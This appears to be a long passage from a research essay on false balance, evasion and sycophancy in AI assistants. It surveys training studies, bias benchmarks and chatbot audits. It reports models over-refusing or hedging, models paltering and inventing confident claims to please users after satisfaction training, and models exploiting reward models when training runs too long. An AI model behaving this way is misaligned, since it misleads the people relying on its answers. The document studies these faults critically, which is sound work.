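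That result is encouraging, but the researchers had also changed the instructions for the people comparing the finished models, telling them to choose the more thoughtful and transparent of two equally harmless replies. Under the new instructions, the older assistant's harmlessness ratings fell late in its training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. Raters following the old instructions had probably rated the same behaviour highly. A developer can therefore greatly change what a model learns by adding one sentence to the raters' instructions.

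With too much training, some models adopted a new stock reply, telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in response to most provocative prompts. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model correctly answered no, then assured the user of their worth and offered to listen. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, but Bai and colleagues judged this by reading replies and did not measure it.

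Both papers deal mainly with harmful requests, so they are only indirect evidence about false balance. A model could explain well why it won't help someone break into a neighbour's wifi and still tell a parent that researchers disagree about the MMR vaccine.

Dropping harmlessness ratings altogether would be a mistake. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares preference models trained on helpfulness, on harmlessness or on both. Those trained only on harmlessness did worse where a proper answer should rank above a refusal. But they did better than the helpfulness-trained models on tests that penalise replies that seem helpful but are misleading or imprecise, including a test of factuality.

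### Rewarding satisfaction instead

If cautious raters lead a model to give empty answers, a developer might try rewarding user satisfaction instead. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" to mean speech made without regard for whether it is true.

Their main experiment used a simulated shop, where customers could see only prices and had to ask an AI assistant about each product's features. They compared small Llama models before and after preference training that rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction. Another AI model labelled the replies for four faults. The researchers also compared the models on prompts about political opinions, human rights and conspiracy theories.

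| Fault | Increase in the shop | Increase on political prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Paltering (true statements that mislead) | 57.8% | 4.1% |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 4.2% |
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 6.1% |
| Weasel words, such as "many experts say" | 26.8% | 9.8% |

After training, customers gave the top satisfaction rating to more than 80% of replies, a much larger share than before. Weasel words increased the most on political prompts, which fits the idea that training rewards vagueness when a clear answer might annoy someone.

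In the shop, though, training made the assistant much less likely to admit ignorance. When one model had no information about the feature a customer wanted, it left the matter uncertain 62% of the time before training and 10% afterwards. It claimed the product had the feature 21% of the time before and 85% afterwards. Customers wanted good news, so training rewarded confident falsehoods over honest doubt. If a worker were excited about putting their pension into company shares, an assistant trained this way might well encourage them to do it.

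The trained models could still identify the facts. Liang and colleagues estimated each model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave in multiple-choice questions, and compared them with its claims to customers. Their "Bullshit Index" is one minus the size of the correlation between the two. It runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means that claims depend less on beliefs. Training raised the index by 0.285. A more knowledgeable model could therefore have the same fault, because the reward affects what a model reports as well as what it knows.

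Paltering also did more damage after training. Its estimated effect on how well customers' purchases suited them went from −0.49 to −0.89, while weasel words no longer had a measurable effect. This pattern may not hold outside a shop, since a vague answer about a vaccine could do more harm than one about a television.

The researchers also tested five widely used models from 2024 on political questions. When asked about political opinions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used weasel words in 36% of its replies and GPT-4o mini in 83%. On conspiracy theories raised in bad faith, GPT-4o mini used them in 91%, which is more worrying because many conspiracy theories are plainly false. But the researchers had no versions of these models from before preference training, so they couldn't show that this training caused the weasel words.

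The labels are also rough. People who rated the same replies agreed only slightly more often than chance, although the AI's labels matched the majority's 70% to 90% of the time. A phrase like "many experts say" may be evasive in one answer and a fair summary in another.

### Why neutral wording sells

Developers also have a commercial reason to reward neutral-sounding answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Andrew Hall of Stanford, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. More than 10,000 Americans rated the replies for slant. On 18 of the questions, they saw nearly all the models' replies as left-leaning. Republicans and Democrats both saw this slant, though Republicans thought it was stronger.

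The researchers then prompted models to take a neutral stance. People found the new replies better and less biased, trusted them more, and were more willing to consider using the model. These replies contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful". A company that trained on such ratings would reward that vocabulary, and the model might learn to use it everywhere.

On the questions in the study, people may have been right to prefer the neutral replies. When asked about the death penalty, an Alibaba model argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. A Google model's neutral reply acknowledged uncertainty and gave strong arguments on both sides, which is a good answer to an open question. The study can't show whether people would also prefer a neutral answer about MMR. Hall warned that what users see as neutral may be factually wrong, and planned to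 study questions where the facts are clear. He thought people might see even a plain statement of facts as biased.

The incentive doesn't make false balance inevitable. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines how several models respond when a user doubts a scientific consensus. The researchers expected the models to resort to false balance, but this was not the main way they failed. Developers may already have trained some models to hold firm on well-known scientific questions. A newly politicised question, or one about the worker's pension, could be harder.

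### How a narrow habit can spread

Training on one kind of question often affects how a model answers others. Askell and Carlsmith warn in Claude's constitution that teaching even narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how the model understands itself. They give the example of a rule to always recommend professional help, which might teach Claude to protect itself from blame. Anthropic's early models behaved in much the same way in 2022, referring mildly displeased users to therapists.

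The same could happen with disputed subjects. Suppose a developer rewards a model for sending every vaccine question to a paediatrician. The model might learn that doctors give good advice on vaccines, or it might learn to avoid saying anything a user could blame it for. If it learns to avoid blame, it will probably also tell the worker to see a financial adviser and tell someone asking about deterrence that the subject is complex, even though the developer never trained it on either question.

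A uniform style can also hide what training has left unchanged. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that a model with alignment training answered all 84 of the study's prompts with neutral replies that covered several perspectives. Yet when the researchers measured partisanship inside the model, almost all the scores were slightly on the Republican side. The model had apparently learned to write in a balanced way without becoming neutral internally. If that style depends little on the evidence, it could easily carry over to questions with one right answer.

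Other evidence suggests that good habits can spread too. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. Training on documents about the constitution also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not results on separate audits.

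The experiments concerned misconduct, so they don't show that explaining the reasons for plain answers would prevent false balance. But they suggest that a trainer should be wary of a model that improves only on questions resembling its training examples. A model trained on "Does the MMR vaccine cause autism?" may answer that question correctly and still say that opinions differ on a less familiar vaccine claim.

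### Training for political consistency

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method designed to make a model even-handed without making it evasive. The method is meant to stop models from treating comparable subjects differently, for example by writing a harsh critique of Christianity but declining to write one of Islam.

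They found that rewarding only an even tone pushed the model towards hedging, refusing and presenting both sides, because a model that is equally unhelpful to everyone looks consistent. Rewarding only helpfulness made it adopt whatever slant the user's request contained. So they used both rewards in the same training run, with about 500 prompts for each.

For tone, the prompts were open requests such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi." An AI judge placed each reply on a scale between a subtly left-wing example and a subtly right-wing one, giving the most points to the middle. It also scored whether the reply reached a real conclusion. The reward was the two scores multiplied together:

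| Reply | Balance | Substance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, with a real conclusion | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Somewhat slanted, with a real conclusion | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced, ending in "the debate continues" | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted, with a real conclusion | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Balanced, but only listing facts | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the scores is a clever choice because it keeps the model from making up for a lack of substance by being balanced. A balanced list of facts earns zero, whereas it would earn 4 if the scores were added.

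The helpfulness prompts asked how good or bad a particular policy, movement or person was. Replies lost points if they refused or offered only "both sides". They scored highest when they took a position, cited specific evidence and addressed strong counterarguments. After training, Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, was more even-handed and more helpful than the larger commercial models in the comparison.

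Phan and colleagues did not test the method on settled questions. They chose topics that clearly divide left and right in American or Western politics, and dropped pure science topics with no policy dimension. They expect the training to leave consensus positions unchanged, and their list of manipulative techniques includes false balance. But if someone applied the tone reward to vaccines and autism, the midpoint between a left-wing and a right-wing answer might well be false balance. The researchers reduced this risk by telling the model that wrote the slanted examples not to make incorrect claims, although an example can still mislead by what it emphasises.

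The helpfulness reward could also favor inaccurate answers. "Tell me how bad the MMR vaccine is" has the same form as the training prompts, and the judge would give high marks to a committed answer with dates and statistics. Its instructions require specific evidence but don't include checking whether the evidence is correct. A developer using this method would need to add a check for accuracy.

Requiring a conclusion could also penalize restraint on open questions. The judge accepts qualified verdicts, but it might mark down an answer about the death penalty for leaving the verdict to the user.

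### A prompt that asks for equal weighing

Writing a prompt takes fewer resources than retraining a model, but it may reduce one fault while introducing another. When Phan and colleagues added Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness to Claude Opus 4.7's prompt, the model's score for even tone rose by about 12 points and its helpfulness score fell by about 12.

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested a prompt for assistants that search a collection of documents before answering. They were concerned that someone might flood the collection with true but one-sided material. In the prompt, they warned the model that the documents may be unbalanced and told it to weigh "the strongest evidence on each side even-handedly" and to reflect both sides if the question is "genuinely contested".

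They also tried changing which documents the model received. Instead of passing on the top five search results, their system chose two that supported a proposal, two that opposed it and one neutral document. They tested both measures on 210 questions, scoring the answers from −1 (all opposed) to +1 (all in favour). These were the averages when planted documents made up about 19% of the debate material on each topic:

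| | Planted documents in favour | Planted documents against |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | +0.37 | −0.33 |
| Prompt only | +0.26 | −0.29 |
| Balanced documents only | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Both | +0.02 | +0.02 |

The prompt did little by itself, presumably because a model can't weigh evidence it hasn't received. Most of the effect came from choosing balanced documents. Without planted documents, combining the two made answers cover more of the relevant arguments and barely changed their rated accuracy.

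Yang and colleagues chose 210 questions that each lack a single widely accepted answer. An average near zero is a reasonable aim on those questions, but it would be a failure on the MMR question, which has a settled answer.

The prompt might work fairly well there. Weighing evidence even-handedly can mean holding both sides to the same standard, by which the large studies easily outweigh parents' reports about when symptoms began. The condition about genuinely contested questions helps too. But the rest of the instructions describe the question as "a contested public-policy question" and forbid the model to say that the documents are insufficient. If the model accepted that description, it would have good reason to take a middle position.

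The document quota is more dangerous. If the first 20 search results don't include two documents on each side, the system checks as far down as the 50th. For a question about vaccines and autism, it would check those results for two anti-vaccine pages, then present them alongside two pages reporting the research. This would create false balance before the model started writing its answer. A developer could use the quota for open questions, but would first need a reliable way to identify them.

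### What a trainer can reward

The simplest change is to score evasive non-answers as failures. The raters' new instructions in 2022 and the penalties in consistency training both support this. In the invented example, if 90% of raters instead of 60% preferred an acceptable plain answer to the empty reply, plain answers would score higher on average whenever the chance of a bad reception was below about 43%, up from 12%.

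But training a model this way would also encourage it to guess. It might give a confident verdict on deterrence because raters mistook "the research doesn't settle this" for a non-answer. Raters therefore need to know what a good answer to each question would contain, so they can distinguish evasion from an accurate report that nobody knows the answer.

A trainer could instead reward answers that make the evidence sound as strong as it is. One way would be to show the answer to readers who don't know the subject and ask them how likely the claim is to be true. Specialists would estimate the same probability from the research, and the model would lose points equal to the square of the difference between the two estimates. If the specialists said 97% and a falsely balanced answer left readers at 50%, the penalty would be 0.47², or about 0.22. An answer that left readers at 95% would lose only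 0.0004.

This reward would penalise false balance, needless hedging, overconfidence and misleading answers made up of true sentences. The support for it is indirect. The Bullshit Index shows that researchers can measure a gap between what a model believes and what it claims, but this reward would compare readers' beliefs with specialists' estimates. The reward would be expensive, and the model would learn any mistakes the specialists made. It would also work only for factual claims, since no panel can supply the correct probability that the death penalty is wrong.

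Training on explained principles has the best evidence on whether behaviour carries over to new situations, which comes from *Teaching Claude Why*. Constitutional AI showed that a short list of written principles could replace many human ratings of harmlessness. The training material could explain why balance helps a user deciding what to think about the death penalty but misleads a parent asking about the MMR vaccine. A model that understood this might handle questions its trainers had never considered. But it might learn to recite the explanation without acting on it, so developers would need to test it on unfamiliar subjects.

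Finally, trainers can mix settled and open questions in the same training run, so that a model must tell them apart to earn full marks. With only open questions, it could earn full marks by always presenting two sides, and with only settled ones, by always giving a verdict. Consistency training supports this by analogy, because each of its rewards produced a shortcut when used alone and combining them blocked both shortcuts.

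The questions should come in closely matched pairs, or the model may learn to decide whether to answer directly based on the topic. "Does the MMR vaccine cause autism?" could be paired with "Should schools require the MMR vaccine?", and "Are humans warming the climate?" with "Should there be a carbon tax?" The savings question could appear once with all of the worker's money at stake and once with a small part of it. Some pairs should be unrelated to politics, so that the model doesn't learn to be vague whenever a subject sounds partisan.

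These options work best together, and I would start with the mixture — it costs little and makes the others safer.

 Penalising non-answers is much less likely to encourage guessing when the training set also contains questions whose right answer is that nobody knows.

A model can learn to exploit any reward if training goes on too long. Anthropic's researchers checked for this in 2022 by dividing their ratings in half and training a separate preference model on each half. They used one to train the assistant and the other only to check it. The two models' scores agreed early in training but later diverged, with higher scores coming from the preference model used for training. A trainer can stop at about the point where the scores diverge, and should also read a sample of replies for new stock phrases, because "the evidence overwhelmingly shows" would be as empty as "this is a complex issue"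 if the model wrote it in every reply.

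## Testing for false balance and evasion, and what the tests have found

A developer who trains an assistant not to steer users needs to check whether it still tells them what the evidence shows. The best-known tests measure political fairness, and an assistant can score very well on them while presenting every question as evenly split. Researchers and journalists have also audited the chatbots people use, but have rarely counted false balance separately.

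### Tests of political fairness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of even-handedness, which means treating requests from opposing political sides with equal depth, quality and willingness. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contains the same kind of request made from opposite sides, such as one for a persuasive essay supporting a Democratic health policy and one for an essay supporting a Republican one. Other requests are for stories, jokes or an evaluation of the evidence.

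Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of answers on whether they were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, whether they acknowledged opposing perspectives, and whether the model had refused. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly on even-handedness.

In 2026 Phan and colleagues, who developed consistency training, ran the same test on newer models:

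| Developer | Even-handedness, 2025 | Even-handedness, 2026 | Opposing perspectives, 2026 | Refusals, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 91% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 37% | 8% |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 53% (Grok 4.3) | 30% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 90% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 42% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 90% (GPT-5.5) | 37% | 1% |
| Meta | 66% (Llama 4 Maverick) | Not tested | | |
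| DeepSeek | Not tested | 82% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 27% | 7% |

The two years' results are not strictly comparable. Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the grader, and Anthropic ran some models with their system prompts, which can change the scores noticeably. But Grok's fall from 96% to 53% is large enough that developers should rerun such tests on every new version.

Anthropic checked the grader by having other models grade some of the same answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed a random 90% of pairs would agree 82% of the time.

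Researchers interpret the score for opposing perspectives differently. Anthropic presents a higher score as a sign that a model considers counterarguments more often. Phan and colleagues report the score without saying whether high or low is better, because they think volunteering opposing views is largely a stylistic choice by whoever trains the model. Their view is reasonable for a persuasive essay, since the user asked for one side, but less convincing when a user asks what the evidence shows. Including an opposing view can mislead a parent who asks about the MMR vaccine, but a user who asks whether executions deter murder can be misled without one.

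OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts. It covers 100 topics, with five questions on each, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. An AI grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
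- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another (asymmetric coverage)
- declining to discuss politics without a valid reason (political refusal)

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Strongly charged liberal prompts affected the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in actual use show signs of political bias. That figure is a poor measure of bias in its political answers, because most conversations aren't about politics.

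OpenAI counts uneven coverage as a fault only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, so a plain "no" to the question of whether the MMR vaccine causes autism should not lose marks. But none of the five faults covers giving space to a view that the evidence doesn't support. An evasive reply about how complex autism is might also pass, because it doesn't openly decline to engage.

Phan and colleagues' own test is better at catching evasion. It uses 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, and the model has to explain how good, bad, right or wrong each one is. One score measures whether the tone is consistent across the pair and the other whether each answer is helpful, so a model that hedges everything scores badly on the second. GPT-5.5 scored 38% for tone and 76% for helpfulness, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 39% and 64%. As in training, though, a model's high helpfulness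 score doesn't show that the evidence supported its answers.

### How a model can pass without answering

A hypothetical example shows what these tests can miss. A developer tests three models on 50 settled questions and 50 open ones. Two users ask each question, one hoping for a yes and the other for a no. The first model presents two equal sides on every question, and the second always gives a verdict. The third tries to tell the settled questions from the open ones and makes a few mistakes.

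| | Two sides to everything | A verdict on everything | Tells questions apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats both users alike | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refuses | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Presents opposing views | 100% | 0% | 52% |
| Gives the supported answer to settled questions | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Presents open questions as open | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 |

All three models have perfect scores for symmetry and refusals. If the developer also rewarded presenting opposing views, the first model would score highest, even though its responses never indicated which answer the evidence supports. A parent who asked it about the MMR vaccine would get a response presenting two sides, whichever answer the parent hoped for.

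A real grader might notice some of this. Anthropic's grading instructions, which *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) reproduces in slightly adapted form, tell the grader to consider accuracy when the user wants information. But the grader finally chooses only whether the model responded in the same way to both sides, so two refusals or two equally misleading answers can count as consistent. Anthropic measures refusals separately, which catches the refusals but not the misleading answers.

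This is a reasonable test of what Anthropic set out to measure. Most of its topics are political disputes where reasonable people differ, and Anthropic acknowledges that other measures of bias might give quite different results. Developers make a mistake only if they treat a good score as evidence that the assistant gives informative answers.

### Two error rates and a slope

A test for false balance needs questions that specialists have already sorted into settled and open. The developer can then calculate two error rates:

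settled shown as open = settled questions presented as open ÷ all settled questions

open shown as settled = open questions presented as settled ÷ all open questions

In the invented example, the model that gives two sides to everything has error rates of 100% and 0%. The model that always gives a verdict has 0% and 100%, and the third has 10% and 6%. Developers should publish both rates, because it is easy to lower one if the other is allowed to rise. Averaging them would give the first two models the same 50% error rate, although they fail in opposite ways.

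The test also needs separate counts for wrong verdicts on settled questions, which are worse than presenting those questions as open, and for non-answers, where the model gives no assessment. If the test left non-answers out of both error rates and didn't report them elsewhere, a model could get a perfect score by evading every question.

A test also needs enough questions to give a precise result. If a model presents 5 of 50 settled questions as open, its true error rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 21%. Detecting a modest improvement between two versions of a model would take several hundred questions. Some of the questions should be newly politicised, because a model may have learned the approved answers to familiar ones without learning to weigh evidence.

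Many factual questions are neither fully settled nor evenly balanced, and two error rates can't describe how a model handles those. The developer could instead compare how strongly the evidence favours each claim with how strongly the answer suggests it. This needs the same two sets of estimates as the accuracy reward proposed for training, one from specialists and one from readers of the answer. Plotting the readers' estimates against the specialists' gives a line with a slope. These numbers are invented:

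| Specialists' estimate | After two equal sides | After heavy hedging | After accurate answers | After overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 50% | 35% | 5% | 1% |
| 25% | 50% | 42% | 28% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 50% | 58% | 72% | 90% |
| 97% | 50% | 65% | 95% | 99% |
| **Slope** | **0** | **0.32** | **0.94** | **1.17** |

A slope of 0 means readers end up with the same belief however strong the evidence is. A slope near 1 means their beliefs follow the evidence, and a slope well above 1 means the answers exaggerate it. The slope can be near 1 even if individual answers are badly wrong in both directions, so the developer should also report the average gap between the two estimates.

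A developer could also test political fairness by calculating the slope separately for claims inconvenient to the left and claims inconvenient to the right. If readers' beliefs followed the evidence closely on one set but much less closely on the other, the model would be hedging in one side's favour. Unlike a comparison of tone, this test would not penalise plain statements that one side is wrong about a fact. Like the training reward, it works only for factual claims.

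### Recording answers that don't answer

In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. They counted an answer as truthful if it avoided false claims, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by replying "I have no comment" every time. They therefore also scored whether each answer was informative, and reported how often answers were both truthful and informative.

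Researchers who study politicians have a more detailed scheme. SemEval-2026 Task 6 was a competition to build programs that recognise evasive answers in interviews with American presidents. Tran and Dinh (2026), in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, list its nine labels, which fall into three groups. They fit an assistant's answers fairly well:

| Group | Label | Invented reply to "Does the MMR vaccine cause autism?" |
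|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | "No, it doesn't." |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | "Vaccinated children are no more likely to have autism." |
| Ambivalent | General | "Vaccines go through many stages of testing." |
| Ambivalent | Partial | "The Lancet has retracted the 1998 paper." |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | "What matters most is protecting your child from measles." |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | "It's great that you take an interest in your child's health." |
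| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer | "I don't discuss vaccines." |
| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | "I don't know." |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | "Do you mean MMR or vaccines in general?" |

The groups don't show which replies are faulty. The implicit reply gives the parent nearly everything they need, and a request for clarification may be sensible. "I don't know" is honest when nobody has answered the question, but evasive when the assistant knows the research.

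The scheme also has no label for false balance. "Researchers disagree about this" is a direct answer, so a coder would probably label it as a clear reply even when it is false. A developer therefore has to record separately whether the assistant answered and whether the answer matches the evidence.

Recognising evasion is harder than recognising refusal. The best system that Tran and Dinh tested identified 75% of the answers in which a president openly declined, but only 19% of those in which a president dodged. Syed and Pedersen (2026), in *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, found that their program misclassified some direct answers as ambivalent because of tentative wording such as "I believe", and some evasive answers as better ones because they contained concrete facts. Human coders agreed only moderately on how to group the answers, scoring 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect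 agreement.

A developer can measure hedging separately. Amayuelas and colleagues had an AI judge rate it on a five-point scale, where 1 means a direct argument with no caveats, 3 means a clear position with several qualifications, and 5 means so many qualifications that a reader can hardly find a position. The scale doesn't measure whether the hedging is justified, so the coder also needs to know how strong the evidence is. An accurate account of the research on deterrence might score 4, which would be far too high for an answer about MMR.

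*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-layer taxonomy of refusals. Coders record whether the model did what the user asked, what reason it gave if it didn't, and how it worded the reply. The reason may be that the model can't do the task, that its rules forbid it, or that the request is wrong. The wording may make the refusal explicit or leave the user to infer it. The taxonomy also has a label for replies that supply something other than what the user requested.

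These last two distinctions are useful for finding evasive non-answers. If the worker asks whether to put their savings into company shares and gets a general explanation of what shares are, the coder can record the answer as an implicit refusal with a substitute. The reason given also matters, because "I can't assess investments" is untrue if the assistant can explain the risk well. Li and colleagues applied the taxonomy to answers to 200 harmful prompts, so their refusal rates don't apply to ordinary questions.

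Most developers will use an AI grader for these tests, and graders can pass evasive answers. Amayuelas and colleagues compared three AI judges on the same pairs of answers. Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9% of the pairs as even-handed, while GPT-5.4 mini rated 97.2% as even-handed. When the researchers examined 12 disagreements by hand, they agreed with Gemini in 11. GPT-5.4 mini had passed answers that switched to a different question, or that listed the arguments the user wanted and then rebutted each one. It seems to have counted any substantial text as doing what the user asked.

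The third judge, Cohere's Command A, rated its own answers 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the other two judges did. Developers should therefore use graders from more than one company and check their disagreements by hand. They could also require each grader to quote the sentence that answers the user's question, and to record a non-answer if it can't find one.

### Audits of chatbots

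An audit published in BMJ Open in April 2026 tested AI assistants for false balance. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 health questions each in February 2025. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The researchers scored each answer for accuracy and completeness, paying particular attention to whether it gave scientific and unscientific claims similar standing.

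Raters judged 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic. These ratings combine false balance with other faults, and BMJ Group gives no separate figure for false balance, so the combined 50% is not a rate of false balance. Questions about vaccines and cancer got the best answers. Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers.

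Only two of the 250 answers were refusals, both from Meta AI, about anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. The chatbots consistently sounded confident and added few caveats. Excessive caution was evidently not the main problem, but a falsely balanced answer can also sound confident.

The researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the problem. Developers have also replaced the models since February 2025. The audit is better evidence of how these chatbots failed under pressure than of how often an ordinary user gets a bad answer today.

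*Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, August 2026) reported 14,400 answers from six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano. The 160 prompts covered ten topics, from abortion to whether DNA carries genetic information. Each prompt stated a belief and then asked a question about it, and half also told the model to focus on evidence supporting or challenging the belief.

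Whatever the topic, model or setting, at most 11% of answers avoided a yes or no, and usually none did. The exceptions were mostly about abortion and LGBT rights. The prompts told the models to "Answer Yes or No", which ordinary users seldom do, so this isn't good evidence that the models rarely evade questions. It does suggest that they usually give a direct answer when asked for one.

The more serious fault was that models tended to take the side the prompt asked for. If they had ignored the instruction to support or challenge the belief, their answers would have matched it half the time by chance. On the DNA question, they matched it 63% of the time. If the models always answered correctly when the instruction agreed with the facts, they gave the wrong answer in about a quarter of the cases where it didn't. Prompts that only stated a belief had much less effect. A test that used only neutral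 questions would miss this fault, and so would a test that looked only for false balance, because the answers picked a side.

Amayuelas and colleagues asked 11 models to write for and against positions on 14 topics in 16 languages. The models hedged an average of 0.43 points more on the five-point scale when arguing against a position than when arguing for it. The gap appeared in every language, ranging from 0.18 to 0.71, and was largest in English and German and smallest in Swahili and Japanese. Among the models, it ranged from 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.88 for Cohere's Aya Expanse.

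The researchers didn't measure how strong the evidence was, so the gap might be partly justified where the prompt led the model to make a weak factual claim. It is harder to justify on questions of values. On immigration, for example, one prompt might ask for a news article supporting "migration flows" and another for an article opposing them. Both requests are one-sided, but the response to the second was likely to contain more caveats.

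The same study shows why developers shouldn't test only one wording of a prompt. The researchers also asked models for neutral passages and measured where each one fell between the model's own arguments for and against. Most of the variation (88%) was between passages by the same model, on the same topic and in the same language. The researchers attribute this variation mainly to the wording of the prompts, because it hardly changed when they removed the randomness from the models' output. Asking "Does the MMR vaccine cause autism?" once, in English, would therefore be a poor test of how an assistant answers parents in general.

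*Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026) is the audit that comes closest to measuring vague neutrality. The researchers asked eight free chatbots to describe 30 sensitive subjects in 15 countries during 2025. Local or specialist experts wrote or checked a short description of each subject, and other experts then used these descriptions as a reference when scoring the chatbots' paragraphs from 1 to 5.

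| Dimension | Range of country averages |
|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 3.75 to 4.69 |
| Suitable tone | 4.00 to 4.56 |
| Factual accuracy | 3.75 to 4.38 |
| Balance (fair coverage of the relevant sides) | 3.38 to 4.12 |

The chatbots sounded neutral more reliably than they covered a dispute fairly. On French secularism, many mentioned "tensions around visible religious symbols" but left out the 2004 ban on religious symbols in schools and the 2010 ban on covering the face. On West Papua, they tended to describe long-standing tensions without conveying the number of abuse allegations against Indonesian security forces. On Romanian hospitals, they explained the funding and staff shortages but largely omitted a series of fatal failures, including hospital fires, that dominated the domestic debate.

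This is a milder form of evasion, because a reader learns that a dispute exists but not what happened or who did it. The researchers averaged the four dimensions to get each chatbot's overall score, so smooth, vague prose could raise that score by earning high marks on two of them. Anyone adapting the method should report the dimensions separately.

The prompts asked for brief descriptions, which may explain some of the omissions. The scores also depend on the experts' judgment, and the researchers acknowledge that another panel might have rated neutrality or balance differently. The researchers chose the subjects for their sensitivity, so the results don't describe chatbots' answers in general.

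### Whether fewer refusals spread more falsehoods

The strongest evidence against pushing assistants to answer more comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard calls this a tradeoff, in which chatbots gained web search and stopped declining to answer, but began repeating what they found on unreliable sites.

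NewsGuard tested ten false claims with three styles of prompt: one that was neutral, one that assumed the claim was true, and one that tried to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). Chatbots are often right to decline the third kind, so some of the refusals that disappeared were probably appropriate.

NewsGuard's figures for two other months in 2025 help to show how much the fall in refusals could explain. In June, according to NewsGuard (2025), 94 of 330 answers contained false claims and 38 were non-responses. The July figures come from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The last column is calculated from the others:

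| Audit | False claim | Non-response | Correction | False claims as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

If the chatbots had simply begun answering the prompts they used to decline, and had been as accurate on those as on the rest, false claims would have risen from 18% to 26%, about half of the actual increase. The other half may have occurred because the declined prompts were harder, or because web search led the chatbots to bad sources. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that developers made chatbots more willing to answer and gave them web access during the same year, so comparing the two Augusts can't separate the effects of these two changes.

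The monthly figures suggest that the choice of claims also matters a lot. From June to July 2025, non-responses and false claims both fell. From July to August, false claims rose by 15 points while non-responses fell by only 5, so the fall in non-responses can account for at most a third of that rise. NewsGuard tests only a few claims at a time, and one month's claims may be much easier to check than another's.

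The change also varied between chatbots. Axios reports that Gemini's rate of false claims rose from 7% to 17%, while Claude's stayed the same. Fewer refusals probably contributed to the overall rise, since a chatbot that doesn't answer can't repeat a false claim. But the figures don't show that being more willing to answer has to make an assistant less accurate. The rate at which chatbots corrected false claims also rose, from 51% to 65%.

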